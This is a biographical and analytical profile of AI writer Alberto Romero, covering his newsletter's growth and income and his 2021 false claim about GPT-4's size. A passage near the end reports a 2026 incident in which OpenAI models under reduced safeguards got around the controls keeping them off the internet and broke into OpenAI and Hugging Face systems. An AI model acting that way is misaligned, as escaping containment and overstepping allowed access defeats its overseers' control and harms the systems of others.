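# Alberto Romero and The Algorithmic Bridge

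## From aerospace engineering to writing about AI

Alberto Romero is a Spanish writer on artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as an aerospace engineer and reportedly worked in machine learning for about three years. In June 2022 he launched The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI and its effects on people, which became his full-time job. The data-science website KDnuggets says in its author note on Romero that the newsletter helps non-technical readers make sense of AI news. Romero describes a broader aim on the newsletter's welcome page, where he calls himself "a writer who once tried to be an engineer" and promises to cover culture and philosophy as well as technology.

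Romero told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge in October 2023 that he had begun writing online with no large following, calling himself "just a random Spanish guy". Because he was not a public figure, his earlier career left few public traces. Most of the available information comes from his own asides or from short profiles, some of which probably repeat what he wrote about himself.

Romero has published mainly on Medium and, later, Substack. Anyone can post an article on Medium, but its recommendation system largely decides which readers see it. Substack is more like a mailing list. Writers email each issue directly to their readers, some of whom pay a monthly or yearly subscription for subscriber-only posts. Substack also has a social feed, called Notes, where writers promote their work and compete for attention. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Year One*, published in June 2023, Romero described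 his time on Medium as being trapped in "an algorithmically-powered game" that determined, by rules he could not see, whether his readers would find him. When he left, he took with him the email addresses he had gathered there.

His main subject is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model takes in some text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After enough rounds over enough text, the model can continue almost any passage, including a question, which it can continue with an answer. The technical primer *Overview of Large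 Language Models* adds that these models share a design called the Transformer, and that developers can adapt a trained model to a particular job through further training, called fine-tuning. A single model can therefore serve many products. The first round of training is the expensive part and requires large numbers of specialised chips, which is how a writer on language models could come to work for a firm that studies hardware.

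### Aerospace, cognition and sign language

The aerospace degree is the best-documented part of Romero's education, because he mentions it himself. In a 2024 post in The Algorithmic Bridge looking back on his year, he called it "a degree I never took advantage of", except that it had made him uncomfortably alert to the noises an aircraft makes during takeoff. He also says in the post that he has kept the newsletter going "without a formal background or previous freelance experience", but he is referring to writing as a trade, not to his technical training.

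He does not name his university there, but an unsigned web profile, YesPress' *Alberto Romero*, lists a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and a later master's in Brain and Cognition from the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Both universities, and the master's itself, remain unconfirmed. The closest support is from the podcast producer LA PIPA Studios (2022), whose notes to the episode *Alberto Romero · Cambrian-AI Research // Bedrock @ LAPIPA_Studios* list the cognitive sciences among his interests. This is weak evidence for the master's, since many people who write about AI are interested in the mind without having studied it.

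The YesPress profile of Romero is promotional from the first line and careless in places. It credits him with three degrees' worth of study but lists only two degrees, counting machine learning as the third. It presents his self-description from the welcome page as a direct quotation but omits several words from the middle. It also says he published on Medium from 2018, but Romero wrote in June 2023 that Medium had been his home for a year and a half before he moved to Substack, which puts the start around the turn of 2021. But the profile's launch date and early subscriber counts agree with Romero's own posts. Whoever wrote it seems to have worked from real material and checked little of it. A plain fact such as the name of a university could well be right, but YesPress alone is not enough to establish it.

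Romero's engineering work is somewhat better supported. LA PIPA Studios published its episode on 1 August 2022 and credited him with three years as a machine learning engineer (someone who builds programs that learn patterns from examples) and more than a year and a half as a writer. YesPress lists him at a company called Showleap from 2019 to 2022, which matches the three years. The match is weaker evidence than it could be because the two accounts may not be independent. The podcast notes praise his "excellent communication skills both written and oral", which reads like a CV, and YesPress may have drawn on the same one. The three years are probably right, but Showleap's name comes only from YesPress.

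Showleap set out to translate sign language into speech and text in real time, so that hearing people who know no sign language could understand a deaf person signing. Startup Valencia's directory entry *Showleap Technologies* lists between 11 and 50 employees. Translating sign language is harder than recognising a set of gestures. The software has to follow both hands and preferably the face as well, since facial expression carries part of the grammar in sign languages. Fluent signers run one sign into the next, so the software has to work out where each begins and ends. Sign languages also have their own word order, so it then has to turn the recognised signs into a Spanish or English sentence. All of this must happen quickly enough for two people to keep talking.

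Startup Valencia writes about the translator as though it were finished, but gives no error rate or number of users and names none of the staff. YesPress says Romero "built a real-time sign language translator", which seems to give too much credit to one developer in a company of at least eleven people. It is unclear what he contributed to the system or how well it worked.

If the dates are right, Romero published his first Medium articles while he still had his engineering job. His interest in AI goes back further. In the subtitle of his October 2024 essay *30 Things I've Learned About AI*, he claims eight years of studying and writing about the subject, which would mean he started in about 2016. Only the last four of those years can have involved much publishing, if his own account of when he began is right.

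A different Alberto Romero also works in AI. AI Engineer's conference biography *Alberto Romero* describes the co-founder and chief executive of Jointly AI, who earlier led a generative AI engineering team at Citibank.

### Cambrian-AI Research

By the summer of 2022 Romero was also an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research. Karl Freund founded the firm in March 2021, after four years as an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy and decades as an executive at companies including IBM, Cray and AMD. In its launch release, the firm offered marketing assistance and consulting to semiconductor and cloud companies and to AI investors (Cambrian-AI Research, 2021). It said Freund's clients included Nvidia, Qualcomm, Intel, IBM, Graphcore and dozens of hedge and mutual funds. The firm also had a 55-page report on competing AI hardware suppliers.

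The trade site insideHPC repeated the news a day later in almost the same words, so its article, *Industry Veteran Karl Freund Launches Analyst Firm Cambrian-AI Research* (2021), does not independently confirm it. *Karl Freund Bio*, on the website of Qualcomm, one of the firm's clients, similarly says that Freund publishes research papers for chip companies and investors and advises them on marketing.

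KDnuggets lists large language models as Romero's speciality at the firm. The firm was devoted to chips, but chip makers had begun to use language models to show what their machines could do. In March 2023, for example, the chip company Cerebras released a set of models that it had trained on its own computers. Training a large model on ordinary graphics processors requires intricate programming to divide both the model and its training text among many chips. Cerebras said that its design needed only the text to be divided. An analyst has to understand both the chip and the model to judge a claim like that. Freund, commenting for SiliconANGLE (2023), treated the release as a demonstration of the hardware.

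Romero's knowledge of the models was already drawing some outside attention. In *AI Is a Celebrity Technology*, Romero (2022) mentions a conversation with two reporters researching language models for a popular television news programme, which he does not name.

It is much less clear what he produced for Cambrian-AI. KDnuggets and IAI TV's *Alberto Romero*, a short author note from a philosophy and ideas site, both give his title but cite no report or article that he wrote for the firm. Forbes is the most likely place to find one. LA PIPA Studios credits him with "words on publications such as Forbes.com", and YesPress calls him a Forbes contributor, which would normally mean that he publishes there under his own name. No Forbes article with Romero's byline has come to light. Freund, however, often writes for Forbes, with well over a hundred posts according to his biography. Romero may have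 drafted or co-written some of these for the firm, which would fit the loose phrase "words on", but this is a guess. The Forbes credit is best treated as unconfirmed until a signed article turns up.

Romero had joined Cambrian-AI by 1 August 2022, when LA PIPA Studios put the firm's name in the title of its episode. He may have joined earlier, but no source gives an exact starting date. YesPress also says he joined in 2024, which is at least 17 months too late.

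It is harder to say whether he still works there. The notes from KDnuggets and IAI TV are undated, and their wording shows only that both were written after the newsletter began. A YesPress profile recent enough to discuss an April 2026 essay calls him an analyst "by day". But Romero's own statements are hard to reconcile with a day job. In June 2024, in *Two Years of The Algorithmic Bridge*, he said that he had worked on the newsletter full-time for two years. Six months later, he wrote that he understood the appeal of having two independent sources of income but that the arrangement would not have worked for him. In May 2025, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Three-Year Birthday Offer*, he recalled his original plan to put all his energy into the newsletter for three years and "find a job" if it could not support him by then.

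Taken literally, those statements rule out any work for Cambrian-AI, even in August 2022, when he was using its name. The simplest explanation is that the analyst work was freelance and too small for him to count as a job. It may have ended years ago. The last dated source that places him at the firm is from August 2022, and the present tense in YesPress is weak evidence that he is there now.

The answer has some bearing on his independence as a critic. Romero says on the welcome page that he accepts no ads, sponsors or partnerships, and that "no company pays me to be their PR guy". Freund's firm sells marketing help to chip makers, who sell more when enthusiasm for AI grows, and Romero often writes against that enthusiasm. Analyst work for such a firm is not sponsorship of a newsletter, and there is no sign that any of Freund's clients influenced what Romero published. Still, readers of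 his early issues on the AI business had fair reason to want to know about the connection, and the welcome page, written about three years into the newsletter, does not mention it.

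## Early articles and the false claim about GPT-4's size

Romero began writing about AI around the time he lost his engineering job. In April 2021 he wrote an article about leaving the field, which he reprinted with comments in The Algorithmic Bridge in 2024 as *5 Reasons Why I Left the AI Industry*. He explains there that he was laid off in late 2020 by a young Spanish startup that was going bankrupt. He doesn't name the company, but it was almost certainly Showleap, because it was trying to build a real-time sign language translator. If so, YesPress is wrong that he worked there until 2022, and he probably didn't write his first articles while working there. In 2024 he was still not sure that anyone had built such a translator.

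The same article may explain why YesPress dates his start on Medium to 2018, although his own account points to the turn of 2021. *내가 AI 업계를 떠난 이유 5가지*, a Korean translation of the article, says that Romero took online courses by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng in late 2017 and joined an AI startup in 2018. YesPress may have confused his start at the startup with his start on Medium. In June 2023 Romero mentioned his "short 3-year career as a writer", which would mean he began in mid-2020, before the layoff. He was probably rounding up, so the best estimate is late 2020 or early 2021.

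### Writing on Medium

Romero's best-known early articles ran in Towards Data Science, a publication on data science and machine learning that Medium hosted at the time. LA PIPA Studios says he also wrote for OneZero, Medium's own technology magazine, and YesPress lists UX Magazine but gives no date. Many readers of Towards Data Science worked with data or hoped to, but Romero also wrote for newcomers, and would explain that artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine able to do anything a human can.

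In the April 2021 article, Romero wrote that he had gone into AI expecting to learn about the human mind but ended up collecting, cleaning and labelling data, "All for a model to say: It's a cat." He argued that AI might never live up to its promises and that the field had been wrong to turn away from the brain. The Korean site Yozm IT published the translation and introduced him as an engineer and neuroscientist. This is weak evidence that he has a master's in Brain and Cognition, since the description probably came from Romero himself. In his 2024 comments, he called one section "more of a tantrum out of broken expectations than anything else".

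His complaint about Medium's algorithm seems to have had a practical basis. One of his Medium articles drew about 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches, yet after a year and a half he had only 700 email addresses to take to Substack. He had almost no way of reaching the readers of one article with the next. A writer in that position has every reason to put his most striking fact in the headline, and the article with 100,000 views had a very striking claim in its headline, which was wrong.

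### One hundred trillion parameters

The article was about the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's planned successor to the language model GPT-3. People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total, so a weight determines how strongly one neuron affects another. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each receive 1,000 inputs has a million weights.

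More parameters let a model capture more intricate patterns but make it more expensive to train and run, and the count alone is a poor guide to quality. *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters*, an article on the technology site The Decoder, gives the example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that could outperform the much larger GPT-3 because DeepMind had trained it on more text.

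GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so 100 trillion would be about 570 times as many. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. One hundred trillion would take up 200 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 2,500 of the best AI chips Nvidia sold in 2021.

The claim that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters came from Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 he was promoting a cluster of chips that, according to the company, could run a network with 120 trillion connections. The largest networks at the time had about one trillion. Will Knight covered the launch for Wired in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Feldman acknowledged to Knight that no model of that size existed yet, but said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several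 years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had invested in Cerebras, also spoke to Knight, but the article does not quote him on the figure.

Romero's version appeared in Towards Data Science on 11 September 2021 under the headline "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3". Before making the claim, he described OpenAI's belief that ever larger networks were the best route to AGI and included an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that raw computing power "misses the point entirely". He also noted that GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so another enormous jump seemed to fit OpenAI's plan.

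Altman rejected the figure that month in an online Q&A with about 250 people, mostly from the LessWrong forum. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*, he said a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. The Decoder relied on an attendee's notes, which the attendee removed after Altman asked for the session to stay off the record.

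Altman was right about the 100 trillion figure, but some of his other remarks were less accurate. He expected GPT-4 to handle only text and to be not much larger than GPT-3. The released model also accepted images and, if later leaks are correct, was about ten times the size of GPT-3. Altman was describing a plan 18 months before the release, and anyone who had relied on his account instead of Feldman's would still have made some mistakes.

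The claim reached its widest audience more than a year later, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and new users wanted to know what was next. A graphic showing a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 had been going around for months, and it now spread much faster. One post of 11 January 2023, which The Decoder reproduced in *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, said GPT-4 would "make ChatGPT look like a toy" and gave the two parameter counts as fact.

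That month an interviewer from StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, asked Altman about the graphic. Altman called the claim "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported, and said of GPT-4's admirers that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture on 20 January. In its coverage of the denial, The Hindu wrongly said that the graphic compared how much data had gone into the two models, when it compared their numbers of parameters.

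### How Romero explained the error

Romero wrote *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation* for The Algorithmic Bridge after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's. He opens by saying that he is responsible, "at least in part", for the claim going viral. He reasons that for some time his earlier article was the only source for the number apart from Wired. He had recognised Feldman's remark as a big story as soon as he read it, and publishing it had felt like a scoop.

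Romero quoted Feldman accurately but then made the claim firmer in his own words. Feldman said "about" 100 trillion, which Romero should have taken as a sign that nobody had settled the design, but the headline read "will have". Feldman said "several years" and Romero changed it to "a few". He now thinks the longer wait was a clue that Feldman may have had a later model in mind. He admits that he could not judge whether the information was true and took it at face value.

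Feldman had a commercial interest in the claim, which may be the best reason to doubt it, but Romero's list leaves this out. A 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would have needed almost exactly the machine that Feldman's company, Cerebras, had just announced. Romero identifies Feldman as the head of a hardware startup but never draws the connection. Feldman may well have believed what he said, but a supplier's second-hand account of another company's unbuilt product needed a second source.

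Romero says Altman's denial came soon after his article, but he did not write about it until April 2022, about seven months later. He mentions that Altman had asked the audience not to share his remarks, but doesn't quite give this as his reason for waiting. The denial was already public by then, and adding a note to the top of the old article would have taken little effort. He eventually added one, which marks the article as outdated and links to newer information.

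The corrective article got about 200,000 views, compared with 100,000 for the original, but two of the images on Twitter got about five million between them. Romero had expected people to trace the number back to his article and find the disclaimer. Few did, or perhaps, he suggests, they found it and preferred the more exciting number. He began correcting people one by one.

The disclaimer in the article reached only people who opened it. On 1 November 2022, months after the correction, a personal blog reposted the opening of *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* with the original headline and no warning. Romero puts much of the blame on this kind of sharing, and argues that people who pass on claims without checking them do as much harm as those who start them by accident. This is a little generous to himself, since the people sharing the number were repeating his headline almost word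 for word.

It is hard to say how much of the spread Romero caused. Anyone could have taken the figure from Wired, and Romero notes that other writers repeated it too. The best evidence for his influence is a comment under the post from the writer of the newsletter Why Try AI, who admitted to spreading the claim, possibly after reading Romero's article, and had just corrected three old posts.

Romero worried that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a period in which disappointed investors and governments withdraw their money, although he did not expect one. A reader complained that he spends a long time building up hype before deflating it, which he only partly accepted. He replied that critics who refuse to acknowledge why people find AI exciting or frightening end up talking to those who already agree with them, and that he saw nothing wrong with popular subjects if he treated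 them honestly. His remedy was to match his wording to how much he trusted a source and how likely the claim was to be true.

### Two later rumours

On 11 November 2022, Romero reported in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (2022) that GPT-4 was almost ready and would "(hopefully)" come out between December and February. He called this a rumour in the headline and attributed it to "several sources", whom he did not name in the free part of the article. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023; Romero, *GPT-4 in 10 Keys*, 2023).

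The forecast was off by two weeks, which was decent given that OpenAI had announced no date and people were still repeating Feldman's "several years". "Almost ready" was also fair. Training had reportedly ended that summer, and Kahn (2023), who talked to the model's developers, wrote in Fortune that OpenAI then spent about six months making it safer and easier to use. Kahn also found that OpenAI would not disclose the model's size, so new rumours about it soon spread.

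The most detailed report of the model's size came on 20 June 2023, when George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. The total would be 1.76 trillion, about a 57th of the number in Romero's 2021 headline. An earlier Semafor report, based on eight anonymous sources, had put the total at one trillion, and OpenAI confirmed neither figure.

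Romero covered the leak in *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. The design that Hotz described is called a "mixture of experts". An ordinary, or dense, model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every word. A mixture of experts contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each word to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one word, so its total is not directly comparable with GPT-3's.

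This time Romero was open about his sources. Near the top he wrote "this is a rumor" and named the people behind it: Hotz; Soumith Chintala of Meta, who had backed Hotz up the same day; and Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft, who had only hinted at it. He pointed out that none of them worked for OpenAI. In the full text of *GPT-4’s Secret Has Been Revealed*, which the magazine CompuNet reprinted in December 2023, he adds that he asked OpenAI for comment and got no reply. He rated the story's credibility as high. An analyst who had tried to work out GPT-4's design gave Semafor a similar description that July, though he may have been drawing on the same leaks.

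Romero was less careful about the conclusions he drew from the rumour. Between caveats, he writes as though the design were settled, and he concludes that OpenAI had kept quiet because GPT-4 was "not that much of an AI breakthrough". That does not follow even if the leak was accurate. He describes eight separate models tied together and wonders whether eight copies of LLaMA, Meta's smaller model, might do as well. But the experts in such a system are normally parts of one network that developers train together, and joining copies of a finished model would not give them the same abilities. He also credits Google engineers with first making the technique work in 2021, but Google researchers had already used it in language models in 2017.

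Over these three articles Romero became much more careful about sources. In 2021 he reported one executive's second-hand remark as fact. By 2023 he was naming his sources, explaining how much each could know and asking the company itself. His headlines improved less steadily, and "GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed" gave no sign that the secret was a rumour.

These three articles are too few to show how accurate Romero is overall, as he published 139 in the newsletter's first year alone. They also aren't a random sample, since the 2021 article is included because it was so wrong and the other two because they discuss the same model. Their results are hard to combine because one claim was wrong by a factor of 57, one was off by two weeks, and OpenAI still hasn't confirmed the third. A fair estimate would require taking a random sample of his articles from several years and comparing every checkable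 claim with what later happened.

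## How the newsletter grew and paid its way

Romero launched The Algorithmic Bridge in June 2022 after realising, he said, how little his friends and family knew about AI. His launch post described an ordinary day to show readers how often they already encountered it, from the social feed they checked in the morning to the series Netflix suggested at night. He argued that people grow up learning traffic rules and social norms, but nobody had taught them when to switch off a recommendation system. He offered to help them learn this deliberately, as he said they would have to.

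Romero promised an issue every Tuesday and Friday afternoon and said he would keep half the content free for the time being. A subscription cost $5 a month or $50 a year, the lowest price Substack allowed, and gave access to every article, the archive and the comments. In practice he gave away more than half. A year later, he told a reader in The Algorithmic Bridge that early on he had put at most one post in three behind the paywall, because he wanted the whole list to grow first. He had charged from the first day, when he had only the 700 addresses he brought from Medium, and advised other writers to wait until they had more. He called paid subscriptions "the ultimate metric" because they brought in the money, but said free readers were the easiest people to turn into paying ones.

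### A thousand new readers a month

Romero has published his subscriber counts irregularly, usually on an anniversary or at a milestone. The last column of the table gives paying subscribers as a share of all subscribers.

| Date | All subscribers | Paying subscribers | Paid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (launch) | 700 | not published | – |
| June 2023 | almost 13,000 | 500 | 3.8% |
| October 2023 | almost 18,000 | over 800 | about 4.4% |
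| March 2024 | 23,512 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| June 2024 | over 26,000 | 1,140 | about 4.4% |
| May 2025 | 37,000 | not published | – |

In June 2024 Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that his list had doubled in a year, which he took as a sign of "a reliable pace of growth". The list had grown by roughly 1,000 people a month since it began, gaining about 12,000 in its first year, 13,000 in its second and 11,000 in its third. It was not on course to keep doubling, because a year of growth at that rate would add only about 46% to a list of 26,000, after roughly doubling one of 13,000.

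Romero does not seem to have published a subscriber count since May 2025. The only later figure is the "40,000+" that YesPress gave in April 2026 or after. At the old pace, the list would have passed 40,000 by the autumn of 2025 and neared 48,000 by the following spring. Either growth had slowed sharply or YesPress was using an old number. Given its other mistakes, an old number is at least as likely.

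Romero attributes most of his newsletter's growth to luck. Romero (2024) presents *How I Got 1,000 Paid Subscribers on Substack* as free advice, then lists four things he did, none of which he had planned. He moved to Substack shortly before it became popular, but only because Medium had closed the in-house magazines he wanted to write for. After trying many other subjects, he settled on AI because it was the marketable one he knew best, though he would have preferred a broader blog. ChatGPT came out about six months after his launch and made his subject famous.

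The fourth piece of luck came through Cambrian-AI Research. Substack lets writers recommend one another's newsletters to people who are signing up, and Dylan Patel was one of the writers who recommended Romero's. Patel's newsletter on the chip industry, SemiAnalysis, was then second among Substack's paid technology publications. By March 2024 his recommendation had brought in 4,314 people, 18% of Romero's list. Romero says he "was collaborating" with Cambrian-AI's Karl Freund when he came to Substack, and he had met Patel through Freund. The wording is consistent with freelance work for the firm, and the past tense suggests that work was over by early 2024. Romero doesn't say how many of Patel's readers went on to pay.

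### The slowdown of 2024

Romero added 830 paying subscribers in 2023 and 160 in 2024. Annual recurring revenue, the amount a year's subscriptions would bring in if everyone renewed, rose by $42,000 in 2023 and by $8,500 in 2024. He reported these figures in The Algorithmic Bridge at the end of 2024.

Dividing the money by the subscribers gives about $51 each for 2023 and $53 for 2024. This fits his prices, since a reader on the annual plan counted for $50, one who paid monthly for $60, and anyone who had joined at a discount for less. So the slowdown came almost entirely from the number of paying readers rather than from what each paid. But both years' figures are net of cancellations, so Romero may have won several hundred new paying readers in 2024 and lost nearly as many old ones.

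Romero wrote that his dashboard that year showed "the horizontalest line I've ever seen". He must have meant the line for paying readers, since the free list was still gaining about a thousand people a month. Far fewer of those new readers paid.

He didn't publish his total for the end of either year, but his other figures allow an estimate. He announced his thousandth paying subscriber in March 2024, so he probably began that year with slightly fewer than 1,000 and ended it with about 1,150. He already had 1,140 in June, so paid growth had practically stopped by the summer. Working backwards, he would have started 2023 with only about 150, worth less than $10,000 a year, after six months of full-time work.

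By the same estimate, subscriptions were worth a little under $60,000 a year at the end of 2024. Substack takes 10% of subscription sales, according to the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next. That would have left Romero with roughly $53,000 before tax and the fee charged by the payment company Stripe.

In June 2024 Romero said he did not know why the slowdown was happening, or whether there was a reason at all. But in the same post he called the market for writing about AI saturated and said that if he were starting again he would not write only about AI. By December he thought he knew the causes, some outside his control and some his own doing, but he would not share them until he was surer.

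A crowded market is a plausible cause. In October 2023 Romero reported in The Algorithmic Bridge that it ranked 31st among Substack's technology newsletters. In June 2025 he still put its rank at "30-something". Its subscriber list had roughly doubled in between, so its competitors had evidently been growing too.

### Writing for the numbers

Romero called 2024 his "audience capture year". Audience capture occurs when a writer with something to lose begins to choose subjects by what the audience rewards. Romero says that when growth stalled, he stopped asking what he wanted to write and leaned towards what he thought would interest his readers. He now considers this his first mistake, because people had subscribed to follow his curiosity.

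He also began checking his statistics every day, even when he had published nothing and had no reason to expect a change. He found it hard to concentrate on the next article and felt his writing getting worse. At first he assumed that weaker writing was causing the slowdown, but later he wondered whether worry about the slowdown was weakening his writing. Both could be true, and it is impossible to tell from what he has published.

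To stop checking his statistics, he bookmarked his drafts folder so that he could start work without passing the dashboard, and took Notes off his home page. "It worked," he wrote. But the post in which he says so opens with his growth figures and then draws lessons from his most viewed and most liked articles of the year. Checking once a year is much healthier than checking every morning, though he was still using the numbers to learn what readers wanted.

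The lessons also conflict. His most viewed article of 2024 was a quick response to OpenAI's o3 model, published in the last weeks of December, and he concluded that he should be fast when it matters. But two of his longest pieces, of about 7,000 and 14,000 words, also made the top five. He had found that readers moved on if he polished an article for too long, and that people unsubscribed if he rushed it and added little. His most liked article was a rant about how much people hate generative AI, which led him to conclude that "people want their beliefs echoed back to them". He was trying to resist the incentive to do that.

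### Five posts a week, at twice the price

None of this made him write less. In 2024 he published 112 articles and 35 weekly news reviews, about 280,000 words in all. He counted 139 pieces in his first year, and the archive in the anniversary post where he gave that count includes the weekly reviews, so the comparable total for 2024 is probably at least 147.

The larger increase came in 2025. In *How I Write So Much as an Overthinker*, Romero (2025) says he moved from three posts a week to five that spring, after two and a half years at three. By June he was publishing about 7,000 words a week and discarding about as many, which he credits partly to having "no other professional obligations". The move was a risk because an earlier trial of four posts a week had not brought the return he expected. He blamed a drop in quality and had promised to publish more only if he could maintain the standard.

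Romero does not seem to have kept up five posts a week. The newsletter's front page lists 12 posts between 9 July and 4 September 2026, or about three every two weeks (Romero, 2026). He may have published more, because the weekly reviews and a newer series of how-to guides have their own pages, and none of the 12 posts appears to belong to either.

Romero raised the newsletter's price twice in 2025. In his *Christmas Special* of December 2024, he announced that the price of new subscriptions would double to $10 a month or $100 a year on 1 January. He said he had put off the decision for more than a year, and that anyone who could not afford the newsletter could still ask for free access. In May 2025 he announced a second increase, to $12 a month or $120 a year from 1 July. Each time, existing subscribers kept their old rate, and anyone who joined before the deadline got 20% off for as long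 as they stayed.

This brought in much more revenue from each new subscriber without charging existing ones more. At $50 a year, Romero needed 170 new subscribers to add $8,500 in annual revenue. At $100, he needed 85. Readers who took the Christmas offer pay $40 a year, a third of the price announced for July 2025. Romero has not published his number of paid subscribers or his revenue since, so it is impossible to tell whether the higher prices put people off.

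The current subscription price is uncertain. Romero's welcome page still lists it as $10 a month or $100 a year. He may have forgotten to update the page after July 2025, but it also advertises the Monday how-to guides, which were not among the benefits he listed that May. If he wrote the page after the second price increase, he may have reversed it.

### What reader funding protects

In May 2025, as his three-year deadline for living off the newsletter ran out, Romero announced, "I made it." He did not disclose his target income or how much he was earning. The estimate of $53,000 before Stripe's fee and tax makes the claim believable for one person living in Spain, and by then new subscribers were paying more. A few months earlier he had called the newsletter his "primary source of income", so he may also have had other income.

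All of these figures come from a dashboard that only Romero and Substack can see, and no outsider has audited them. He published several of them in posts that also sold subscriptions. However, the revenue matches the prices, and the counts from different posts form a smooth line. He also described the bad year in detail in a post that offered a discount, when he could have reported only the growing free list. The figures are probably accurate but incomplete, which is the bigger problem. Romero stopped giving a paid total after June 2024, just as it stopped growing. Subscriber counts also don't show how many recipients read the emails.

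Romero asks readers to pay so that he can stay independent. Without sponsors, he argues, he can say what he thinks about an industry with a lot of money to spend on publicity. Refusing sponsors, as Romero does, used to be normal on Substack, but Axios' *Substack hires Dan Robbins as head of brand sponsorships* (2026) reports that the company now embraces sponsorship as a second source of revenue alongside subscriptions.

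The policy does protect Romero from the danger he describes, because an AI company that dislikes an article has no contract to cancel. No single reader has much power over him either, since one cancellation in 2024 cost him about $50 a year. But readers who share an opinion can leave together, so a writer who depends entirely on subscriptions is under pressure not to drive them away. Romero's account of 2024 is good evidence of this pressure, because he had no sponsors that year and still ended up writing what he thought other people wanted.

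He admits only that it affected his choice of subjects and doesn't say that he ever changed a conclusion to please subscribers, but it may also have affected his tone well before 2024. In June 2023 he told readers that he had spent the first year fighting hype and that, having established himself as a critic, he now felt free to express his "long-jailed optimism". He was confident they wanted more of it. In the same post he asked them to fill in a survey so that he could steer the newsletter towards what he jokingly called their "collective arithmetic mean". He ran the survey again the next year and told readers it was a chance to influence the newsletter's direction.

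## What he has argued about AI since 2022

In the post that launched The Algorithmic Bridge in June 2022, Romero wrote that the systems people call AI "are dumb". He said they did simple tasks with impressive accuracy and were getting better at finding patterns in data, but didn't understand the world because they had no access to it. He allowed that this might change. He also told readers not to think of AI as separate from its makers. He held those people responsible for all the consequences, because scientists have the ideas, engineers turn them into code and companies pay to deploy the result.

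His judgement of the systems is now badly out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Romero had said he was describing "the current reality", so the proof doesn't make him wrong about 2022, but it does count against his reasoning because it shows that models that learn mostly from text can do original mathematics without direct access to the world.

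He had also denied that AI systems make decisions "with agency and volition". That is harder to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that the models got around the controls separating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says these actions conflicted with the tasks OpenAI had set. Romero reviewed the incident on 2 September in the post *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About*.

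His point about responsibility has held up better, because OpenAI chose the tests and lowered the safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero described his first year as a fight against hype and promised more optimism, but said he would not neglect his critical side. One reader replied that he had never seemed "an all-out pessimist". Many of his essays reach two verdicts at once, and in *10 Controversial Things I Believe About AI* he says he tends to avoid getting too close to any one position for fear of losing sight of what is valuable in the others.

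### Extinction and regulation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the dangers of AI. That week, Romero argued in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* (2023) that most journalists and readers had misunderstood Hinton. They had noticed how frightened he was and how many experts agreed, but had not considered whether he was confident that his fears would come true. Romero thought Hinton was worried "because he doesn't know". Researchers could barely explain the models they already had, so he saw no way for anyone to predict what later ones would do.

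This fairly corrects anyone who reported the danger as an established fact. But it gives no reason to worry less, because not knowing the odds doesn't make them low. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, argues that even a small chance of catastrophe calls for tremendous caution, according to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, for instance, is as bad on average as killing 80 million for certain.

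Hinton's worry came from more than ignorance. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Romero defined the risk as an advanced AI wiping out humanity, on purpose or by accident, but the danger may not depend on what the AI itself does. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. That problem would remain even if the AI always did as its users asked.

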